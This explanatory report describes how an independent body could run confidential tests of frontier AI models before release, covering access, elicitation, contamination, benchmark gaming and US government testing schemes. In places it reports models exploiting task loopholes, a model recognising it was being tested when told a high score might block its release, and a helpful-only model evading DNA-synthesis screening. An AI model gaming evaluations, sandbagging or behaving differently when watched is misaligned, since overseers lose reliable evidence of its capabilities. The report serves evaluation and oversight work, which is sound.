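# How an independent body could hold confidential tests of frontier AI models and apply them to release decisions

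## What would such a body do, from receiving a model to reporting on it?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, called developers, test them before release, meaning before making them available to the public or to selected customers. Developers also let a few outsiders run their own tests. An evaluation body would do such testing as its permanent job. It would hold tests that no developer has seen, run them on frontier models before release, and report the findings to whoever decides whether to release each model. Some government institutes and private groups already do parts of this.

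A test suite is a set of tasks with scoring rules. The tasks can be multiple-choice questions, open questions that a grader marks against a list of criteria, or whole computer systems in which the model has to find a hidden string of text. If the suite is private, the body withholds the tasks and answers from developers and the public. The main reason is to prevent contamination, which happens when test tasks or their answers get into a model's training data and raise its score, even if its ability has not improved. In 2026, OpenAI's flagship model, Astra, scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI was worried about contamination, so it built a second benchmark from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

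### What the tests look for

Most of this testing concerns a short list of severe harms. The Frontier Model Forum reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that its members, who are developers, test whether a model can help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automate sophisticated cyberattacks, or carry out AI research by itself. Some also look for deception and attempts to escape control. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds effects on society, such as manipulation of people's beliefs, and the strength of a model's safeguards. Safeguards are measures such as refusals, filters and access limits that reduce the harm a capable model can do.

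Several developers have published safety frameworks that connect such tests to decisions. These frameworks set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards or restrictions. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target, start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Neither condition includes a test score, so somebody has to judge whether a model's results show that it meets one of them.

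### One model through the cycle

Suppose a developer called Larkfield has nearly finished a model called Heron. Both are invented, but the practices and figures in this example come from real tests.

Larkfield first tells the evaluation body that Heron is coming, probably late in the process. Dave Kasten of the research nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Larkfield's own staff may have worked with Heron for weeks by then, and a test timed to the release date comes too late for anything that goes wrong during this internal deployment. At this stage, Larkfield wants to keep Heron's design, planned launch date and in-house test scores from competitors. The body knows almost nothing about Heron but has to keep its own tests secret.

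The UK institute described how it handles this stage in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which it wrote in 2024 after about a year of testing. It gives each company and each testing exercise a separate code name, and it limits knowledge of an exercise to a named list of people. Staff write, review and approve the experiments before the model arrives, along with a draft of the report, and leave open only what they cannot settle without the model, such as the final prompts. This practice, which researchers call preregistration, saves time and makes it harder to change the standards for judging the results once they are in.

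The body then picks its tests. The easiest check is whether Heron is more capable than earlier models, which automated test suites can establish within days. If it is, Forum members may go on to check whether it supplies a skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence currently stops attackers. The most demanding tests simulate a long stretch of an attack, with novices attempting safe stand-in tasks, some with the model's help and some without. The UK institute similarly sorts its work by effort. A light automated round takes one to two weeks including checks and write-up, a round with hand-tuned testing takes another one to two weeks, and a full round of expert probing, sometimes with trials on human subjects, can take several more. The full round, which is meant for the most worrying models, does not fit within 10 to 14 days' notice.

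Larkfield learns which fields the tests cover, but not the tasks themselves. It would like to see the tasks for the good reason that a score on an unseen test is hard to interpret, but also for the bad reason that it could train Heron to pass.

Larkfield then gives the body access to a checkpoint, a saved version of Heron from one point in its training, usually through an API. The body's computers send prompts and receive answers while the model stays on Larkfield's servers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the typical arrangement so far and argues instead for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. Such assessments remain rare. OpenAI's chief executive promised outsiders "employee level" access, but the pilot programme looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI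 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

How much should the body be able to see of Heron? Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- Black-box access lets evaluators send prompts and read outputs, sometimes with the model's written reasoning.
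- Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each next word, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data.
- White-box access opens the internal states completely.

Each step makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but also exposes more of what Larkfield wants to protect. An evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and architecture from word probabilities alone.

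The UK institute's list of needs spans these levels. It wants the version that Larkfield plans to release and also a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It wants to switch the other safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (give it extra training on chosen material). The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, from the nonprofit SecureBio, shows why both versions matter. One task was to design genetic sequences that slip past the screening tools of companies that sell synthetic DNA. The version that OpenAI planned to launch refused outright. The helpful-only version set a new high score and got past one commercial screening algorithm on most attempts, though by a method that an attacker would find inconvenient in practice. An evaluator with only the launch version would not have learned what the model could do if someone got round its refusal.

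Testing also exposes the body's questions to Larkfield, because every prompt reaches Larkfield's servers. If Larkfield logs the prompts, it has a copy of the questions. The UK institute therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests. Such guarantees are promises, and stronger protections would have to come from contracts and technology.

The body now tries to get the best performance it can from Heron, a process called elicitation. It can use better prompts, extra training, tools, and a better harness, which is the software around the model that lets it work through many steps and recover from mistakes. Elicitation can change the result a great deal. OpenAI reports in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that, in a UK test of cyberattack skills, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments)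 improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still climbing at the highest budget, so the score there is a lower bound on what the model can do.

Elicitation can also push a score too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. To prevent this, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using a handful of tasks for first experiments, typically 70 to 80% of the suite for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together public bodies from ten members including the UK, the US and the EU. The network treats those shares as a rule of thumb. The rule still has a drawback for a body with a small private test suite, because most of its secret tasks would never count towards a result.

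Larkfield knows best how to get Heron to perform at its best. The UK institute asks for regular technical discussions with a developer's staff to get this kind of advice. But Larkfield benefits if Heron scores low on a dangerous skill, so the body cannot rely on its advice alone. SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on elicitation but chose the methods itself, which seems the right division of roles.

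Human experts score Heron's work, or a second AI model does so using the experts' marking criteria, and the body compares the results with those of people and earlier models. Someone then has to read what Heron did, because some of its successes may come from exploiting loopholes. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete. Its estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers threw out the successes in which the model had exploited a loophole. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is harder to correct for. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly on purpose by letting it understand that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test.

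By this point the body may know things about Heron that Larkfield doesn't, and it has to decide how much to share. A list of the tasks Heron solved would help Larkfield fix the problem, but it would also show Larkfield what to train against. In its published principles, SecureBio says it reports only summary statistics, without solutions or scoring details. Its draft report also states which version it tested, under which settings and for how long, and whether the access was good enough. It leaves out anything that would help someone build a weapon.

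Larkfield reads the draft before anyone outside does and can reply to it. Under SecureBio's rules, a developer may mark confidential business information for removal but cannot remove an unfavourable result. Larkfield may also have a fair complaint about the testing, because tasks sometimes have a wrong answer key or a missing file, and a poorly built harness can make a model look weaker than it is. But Larkfield cannot show that a task is broken if it has never seen the task.

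The release decision comes next, and today Larkfield normally makes it. The decision can fall between full release and refusal. When OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, it delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards and tested them again. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of attempts to trick the model into cyber misuse, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then planned a release that would at first give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI made these decisions itself, under its own framework. Whether an outside result could bind such a decision is a separate design question.

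Larkfield will add safeguards to Heron or continue training it after the test, so the body will have to test again or admit that its report describes a different model. SecureBio saw several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and had to take on trust which one represented the launch version. After the limited release, SecureBio tested the biological safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%. The UK institute would also retest when a developer gives a model new tools or when outsiders find a new way around the model's safeguards.

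### Four jobs, in one institution or several

Heron's path involves four jobs: writing and keeping the tests, running them, judging the results against a criterion, and deciding on release. One institution could do all four, but existing arrangements mostly divide them among several.

Writing tests takes specialists, and the tests themselves must be checked. The UK institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* requires test writers to show that a person or a frontier model can complete at least one sample of the test, since an impossible task would make every model look safe. The European Commission has hired a consortium, led by the research group FAR.AI and including SecureBio, to supply and build tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk for the Commission's own assessments. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* announced an earlier American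 arrangement, in which Scale AI and the US government's AI Safety Institute agreed to develop tests together. Scale would run them, and developers would choose whether the government saw the results. Sharing the work this way saves a government from building its own testing operation, but it also means that more people hold copies of the tests.

Judging the results is the job that existing arrangements are most likely to leave to the developer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on SecureBio's test of niche biological knowledge, higher than any human expert, but that score alone is not enough to decide whether the model is too dangerous to sell. The UK institute eventually wanted to define in advance which results would cross a threshold. In 2024 it thought the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Some American campaigners would nevertheless hand the checking to independent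 verification organisations (IVOs), private evaluators that a public authority licenses or designates.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may separate the people who assess a model from those who decide whether to release it, to shield the assessors from project pressure. The same reasoning favours having an outside body report its findings without making the release decision, although such a body has little leverage if the developer ignores it.

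### Demands that pull against each other

The conflict is easiest to measure in speed. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five for Astra and narrowed its assessment to fit, but NPR found that it got four. A longer window costs the developer money and may delay a launch, and the model can change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the version customers get. The UK institute has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but nobody has settled how similar the two models must be.

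Independence is hard to combine with expertise, because the people who can test frontier models well have usually worked with or alongside those who build them. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on AI evaluation for the UK government, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, so their careers will probably have crossed with developers'. A body that hired only people from outside the industry would have fewer conflicts of interest but would test models less well.

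The hardest conflict to resolve is between secrecy and accountability. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), calls for enough disclosure that readers can judge an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. A private test suite deliberately rules out much of that. Notes from a discussion among evaluators, published by the AI Security Institute, list what to share as an open question. A developer whose launch is delayed by a hidden test will want to see the tasks, and so will members of the public who have to trust a passing result. But showing the tasks to more people makes a leak more likely.

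## Why keep the tests secret, and how long does a secret test stay useful?

Developers train their models on text from much of the internet, so a published test can end up in the training data even if nobody intends it. SWE-bench Verified is a well-documented case. It consists of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from real bug reports on public code. A model reads the report and the code and writes a repair, which counts as correct if it passes tests that the model can't see. The human programmers' repairs are also public.

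OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company checked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could see the answers, so another model checked the worst cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Each of the three models could reproduce the human repair, or exact wording from the task description, for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's ID alone. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning which software release had introduced it. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the test. It doesn't say how many tasks were contaminated, so we don't know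 how much contamination raised the models' scores.

### How much contamination changes a score

Researchers measure the effect by writing a second, unpublished version of a test and comparing models' scores on the two versions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school maths problems. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, but the scores of the frontier models of the time dropped little or not at all.

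For *MCP-Atlas*, Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks in which a model has to find and use the right software tools. They split the tasks at random, published 500 and kept the other 500 private. Across 20 frontier models, the public score ranged from 0.8 points below the private score to 9.6 points above it, and most models scored higher on the public half. They call this an audit signal, not proof of contamination, which seems right. With 500 tasks in each half, chance alone typically produces gaps of about 3 points, and because every model took the same two halves, a slightly easier public half would favour all of them. But chance is a poor explanation for a gap of 9.6 points.

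Other comparisons find no gap. On *GIM* (2026), a test of tasks that combine several mental skills, public and private results for 47 model configurations correlated at about 0.97, and no model did suspiciously well on the public part.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) offers an explanation that fits both kinds of result. If every model has been trained on the test questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking changes little. Xiao and Cheng reanalysed the answers of 47 public models to original questions from four well-known tests, paraphrases of those questions, and new, unpublished questions. The ranking on the original questions correlated at 0.997 with the ranking on the paraphrases and at 0.972 with the ranking on the unpublished questions.

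That is more reassuring for people who run a leaderboard than for an evaluation body. The body has to compare one model's score with a capability threshold, so the score itself matters, and Xiao and Cheng agree that contamination raises scores. The models they studied are also old, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

Their most useful result for an evaluation body comes from 74 further models whose training included a known amount of test material. Training on the original questions raised scores on those questions by about 19 points relative to the paraphrases, which made the cheating easy to detect. Training on paraphrased questions produced no such gap. The researchers detected it only by using the unpublished questions, on which these models scored about 33 points lower than on the paraphrases. So a body that only rewords public questions can fail to catch a developer that has trained its model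 on reworded questions.

### Deliberate training and dangerous questions

A developer can raise its score without copying any questions, by writing thousands of similar ones or adjusting the model until the score improves. Truong, Wang and colleagues review economic models of this kind of gaming in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, and most of those models support hiding at least part of a test. But in one model, secrecy makes the results less accurate when the tester doesn't know what the people being tested believe about the test. Another suggests that several companies could pool their results to work out what a fixed hidden test contains.

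Developers want low scores on tests of dangerous skills, so training towards such a test would mean teaching the model to fail or refuse the tested questions while it can still answer closely related ones. This gives false reassurance, which is worse than the false alarm that accidental contamination of a weapons test may raise. Preventing such training is perhaps the strongest reason to keep tests of dangerous skills secret.

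Some tasks are also dangerous in themselves. A realistic question about getting past DNA screening, together with its marking criteria, is close to a set of instructions. To make *The WMDP Benchmark*, a test of weapons-related knowledge, safe to publish, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) filtered out sensitive material and asked about neighbouring knowledge instead. Anyone can check the questions, but they measure only a proxy for the skill people worry about. Questions that would teach an attacker something need to stay secret even after the test is retired, because they remain just as dangerous.

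### What outsiders can't check

Besides contamination, OpenAI objected to flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full 500. Most often, the hidden tests required a detail, such as a particular function name, that the task description left out. If a model that hasn't seen the answers can't solve any of the 82, its highest possible score is about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

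OpenAI advised everyone to switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it and withdrew the advice. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, classed 200 of the 731 as broken (27.4%). Human engineers, five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Frontier models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models that score 80.3% must be passing some of them, which is possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete repairs.

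Outsiders could have done much of this work, since the tasks were public. With a private test suite, only the body and the people it trusts can look for mistakes.

FrontierMath, a private test of advanced mathematics, had both hidden mistakes and a hidden conflict of interest. The research organisation Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest take days. The contributing mathematicians signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3 and claimed a score of about 25% on FrontierMath. A new version of Epoch's paper, released the same day, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

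Many of the mathematicians involved had not known that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath. The LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement, and Epoch AI then gave the details in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show them to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor.

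Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying under the LessWrong post, called the lack of openness a mistake. He said that the contract had stopped Epoch from revealing where the money came from and what OpenAI could see. In a slightly different account, Epoch said that it could have told contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but had failed to do so systematically. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Several commenters doubted that a written promise would have helped much, because OpenAI could gain a lot without training on the problems, by testing one experimental model after another on them and keeping whatever worked.

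Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, which was still being prepared, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI would receive the statements of the set's 50 problems but not the solutions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected that a real check needs problems that nobody at OpenAI has seen. He has a point, since a company that has the statements can pay mathematicians to solve them.

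In January 2026 Epoch found faults in two of its hardest problems and in one of the few it had published, where several models had correctly answered the question as misstated (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* has the log). In May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of 12 June changed 135 of the 350 problems and dropped 12, so errors had affected 42% of the test (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked much as before on the new version but all scored higher, so the errors had made every model look weaker than it was. In a test of dangerous skills, errors like these could lead to a model's release by understating what it can do.

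Publishing the tasks might not have prevented these errors. SWE-bench Pro's tasks were public, and about 30% of them were still broken. In both cases, an organisation found the errors by reviewing the tasks systematically, with AI systems doing much of the first pass. A body with a private suite can do the same, but it has to plan and pay for the review itself, because outsiders won't do it for free.

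### Keeping the questions secret and the method public

Truong and colleagues suggest hiding a test's content and publishing its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is the statement of what the test measures and the evidence for that statement. The SAT, the American college entrance exam, works roughly this way. Its owner guards the questions but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US standards institute NIST does something similar when it tests face recognition software on images that the vendors never see.

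This is a sensible starting point for an evaluation body, with two reservations. Truong and colleagues would also hide scoring thresholds. That may be fine for a leaderboard, but a developer whose launch depends on a result should know what standard it has to meet. And a public design doesn't reveal a wrong answer key. Readers could have studied everything Epoch wrote about FrontierMath's purpose without finding one of the 147 faulty problems. (Who should inspect methods that the public can't see is a question for the section on oversight.)

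Some arrangements also publish part of the content. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of puzzle tests called ARC-AGI, divides its tasks into tiers. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize uses the semi-private tasks to test commercial models through their APIs, so the developers could log those tasks. It saves the private tasks for contest entries that run on the contest platform's computers without an internet connection. The second edition, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 evaluation tasks in each tier. By this standard, most outside testing of frontier models is only semi-private, although Google DeepMind (2026) has piloted a system that hides the prompts from the developer and the model from the evaluator.

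Publishing part of a test can also help catch cheating. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai legal questions, has a published part, a hidden part and a reserve. For 13 models, average scores on the published and hidden parts never differed by more than 0.16 points. If a later model does far better on the published part, it was probably trained on those questions.

A body can also prove that it didn't change a test after seeing the results. Before testing starts, it publishes a hash of the test file. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. If the body later releases the file, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The body should add a long random string to the file before hashing it, or someone who guesses a short question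 could confirm the guess. If it hashes each task separately, it can release the tasks one at a time. A hash doesn't guarantee that a task is any good.

Releasing retired tasks lets outsiders look for mistakes, though only after the tasks have been used, and gives developers specific tasks to dispute. It also shows developers the style of the tasks still in use. Tasks that would help an attacker can't be released even after they are retired, and these may make up most of a suite on biological weapons.

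### How a test wears out without a leak

Sometimes a test stops being useful because models get good at it. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June 2026, which left little room to tell stronger models apart. A test can also become less useful when its answers are made public for unrelated reasons. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* is a set of 68 problems linked to the mathematician Paul Erdős. Solutions to many of them became public in October 2026, when OpenAI released over 700 proofs.

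Repeated use also damages a test, though less noticeably, because the developer learns something about the test from every score the body reports. Suppose that a suite has 400 tasks and that a model would get 50% of all possible tasks of this kind right. Its score on these 400 will differ from 50% by chance. The standard error, the typical size of that difference, is the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 400, or 2.5 percentage points.

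Now suppose that the developer submits 20 equally good versions of the model, and that luck affects each score independently. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The developer can therefore expect its top-scoring version to get about 54.7%, which is 4.7 points too high, even though nobody has leaked a task. With 100 versions, the expected error is 6.3 points. With 20 versions and only 100 tasks, it is 9.3 points.

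Versions of one model tend to get the same tasks right, which shrinks the effect. If their scores have a correlation of 0.75, the error for 20 versions halves to 2.3 points. On a test of dangerous skills, the developer would pick the version with the lowest score, and the model would look safer than it is by the same arithmetic.

Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, and published only the strongest. If the versions had been equally good and the random errors in their scores independent, choosing the best of 27 would have raised the published score by about two standard errors.

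A developer that learns from each score can do much more damage. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on contests in which entrants have the questions but not the answers. On a test of 400 yes-or-no questions, the attacker submits random answers many times and notes only whether each attempt scored above or below half. It reverses the answers in attempts that scored below half, then answers each question by majority vote across all the attempts. It can expect to score about 65% after 100 attempts and about 79% after 400 without knowing anything about the subject, though it would still score 50% on any other questions.

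An evaluation body is in a better position than that, because developers normally don't have its questions. OpenAI does have the statements of FrontierMath's holdout problems, but random guessing doesn't work when the answer is a large number or a formula.

Evidence from real contests is mixed. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), one team's account of its own contest entry, found that large improvements on the public leaderboard held up on the hidden data while small ones did not. The leaderboard used 103 images, so small differences were mostly noise. ARC Prize had a similar worry about its original private set, because four contests had used the same 100 tasks and entrants had received about 10,000 scores on them. But *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and final rankings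 in more than 100 contests and found little sign of serious overfitting. A suite of several thousand tasks can probably be reused many times, but a suite of a few hundred expert-written weapons tasks needs more care.

### Limiting what each score gives away

*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to answer many questions about a hidden data set while keeping it valid as a test. The analyst works on an open data set, and a guardian keeps a second one hidden. When the analyst asks how well a model does, the guardian computes the answer on both sets. If the two answers are close, the guardian returns only the open-set answer, which the analyst could have computed alone. If they are far apart, the analyst has probably fitted the model to quirks of the open set. The guardian then returns the hidden-set answer with a little random noise added, and deducts one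 from a fixed budget of such answers. Once the budget runs out, the guardian has to find new data.

The method guarantees, with high probability, that every answer is close to the truth, even if the analyst chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the hidden set, as long as few of them reveal a large gap between results on the open and hidden sets. An evaluation body could adapt this by treating its published sample as the open set. As long as a model's public and private scores roughly agreed, the body would tell the developer only that they agreed.

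The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed as a defence against attacks like the one above, is simpler. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so an entrant gets no credit for a small lucky gain and learns very little from it. Blum and Hardt prove that the displayed score stays close to the true score of the best entry so far, however entrants choose their submissions. Up to a constant factor, the error is at most the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* the number of tasks. This bound grows very slowly with the number of submissions, so it depends mainly on the number of tasks. For 20 submissions and 400 tasks, it is about 28 percentage points even if the constant is 1.

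Neither proof guarantees much for a test suite as small as experts typically write, so the body has to rely on simpler rules based on the same logic. It can limit how many versions a developer submits. In the example, testing 3 versions instead of 20 reduces the expected error from 4.7 points to 2.1. The body should also record every version it tests, so that a developer can't quietly drop the bad results.

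The independent body can give the developer coarse scores. With a standard error of 2.5 points, bands narrower than about 5 points mostly reflect noise. Coarse scores only slow a determined developer down, because the attack on yes-or-no questions works even if the developer learns just whether a score is above or below half. The body therefore has to limit submissions as well. Whoever decides on release can still receive the exact figures. If the developer makes that decision, the exact figures can't be kept from it, which is one practical argument for giving the decision, or at least the full report, to someone else.

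Finally, the body has to replace tasks on a schedule. Truong and colleagues argue that a hidden test also needs regular rotation, new items and limits on repeated exposure. New tasks may be harder or easier than old ones, so the body should keep some old tasks in use for a while and run earlier models on the new ones to keep scores comparable from year to year. A commenter on the LessWrong post, working from Epoch's job advertisements, estimated that FrontierMath paid $300 to $1,000 per problem and cost $400,000 to $2 million in total. At those rates, writing replacements for a quarter of a 400-task suite each year would cost $30,000 to $100,000. Given FrontierMath's 42%, the body should probably budget as much again for checking the new tasks.

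## Which governments already test unreleased models with undisclosed tests?

As of early December 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom test frontier models before release and keep much of their test material confidential, but neither can require developers to take part. The European Commission can demand access to a model and have it taken off the market, although these powers probably apply only once the model is on sale. China requires public chatbots to pass an assessment before launch, and its regulator asks them questions that the developer hasn't seen, but the assessment is mostly about politics and illegal content.

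### The United States: voluntary agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the older of two American testing arrangements. It is a small office in NIST, the standards institute that also tests face recognition software. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

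CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reported in *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The original agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release but did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026.

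NIST's announcement of those agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, describes the tests only as covering capabilities and risks that matter to national security. CAISI had revealed a little more in September 2025, when it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. CAISI is probably too small to employ its own specialists in every kind of weapon, but evaluators from across the government can also take part in its tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes.

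The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Classification protects test questions better than a private evaluator can, because leaking a classified question is a crime, while leaking a private one is usually only a breach of contract. But a developer's staff need a security clearance to inspect a classified question they want to dispute.

Developers frequently provide CAISI with versions of their models that have reduced safeguards or none. If a model turns out to be dangerous, CAISI can tell the developer and the rest of the government, but it can't delay the release. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements".

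By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. That total appears to include tests done both before and after release, and a tested model could remain unreleased for many reasons. Outsiders can't easily find out more. In November the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the office, which has no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August.

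CAISI's record shows that competing developers will let the same outside body test their unreleased models with the safeguards off. They probably cooperate partly because CAISI cannot block a launch, and they might be less willing to work with a body that could.

### The United States: the classified cyber tests

Trump created the second arrangement on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the following process, in consultation with NIST and others:

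1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model does meet it, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
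4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that the partners can use the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

A developer therefore has to volunteer twice, first for the benchmark and then for the longer period of access. Under the order, the 30 days end when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be well before its public release, although news reports usually describe them as the time before public release. The 30 days are a maximum, and earlier drafts allowed 90, as CyberScoop reported in *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, so even the full period is barely longer than the 20 business days that AEF-1, the voluntary standard for outside evaluations, treats as a common minimum.

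Under the order, a model that meets the threshold qualifies for government access and the partner scheme, but its developer doesn't have to add safeguards or wait for a result. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn exactly what they found. The order also states that nothing in this part authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement.

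Its scope is also narrow. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so if CAISI doesn't test for biological weapons and loss of control, nobody will. David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that officials had agreed to apply the order only to models with a "meaningful step-change" in cyber capabilities, such as Anthropic's Mythos, and not to incremental versions of existing models. If the agencies follow that reading, a developer could make a large advance through a series of small upgrades, none of which qualifies for testing.

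The agencies met their deadline of 1 August, but the White House would not disclose what the finished framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It invited industry partners to a meeting about the framework on 4 August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, though he did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

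The framework was still confidential on 10 September. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even say whether a company took part. One participant, OpenAI, has identified itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". In October the Federation of American Scientists objected in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that there was still no public definition of a covered model and that the NSA both set the standard and decided which models met it.

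By early December, there was no public sign that the government had released the text. Officials met six AI companies on 3 December to discuss a separate voluntary accord, under which each company will hire its own external auditor by the end of the year (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)).

We can't learn much from a test whose threshold, participants and results are all unknown. But a government opposed to licensing AI still built secret tests, and at least one leading developer submitted its flagship model to them. We don't know whether a result has ever changed a release.

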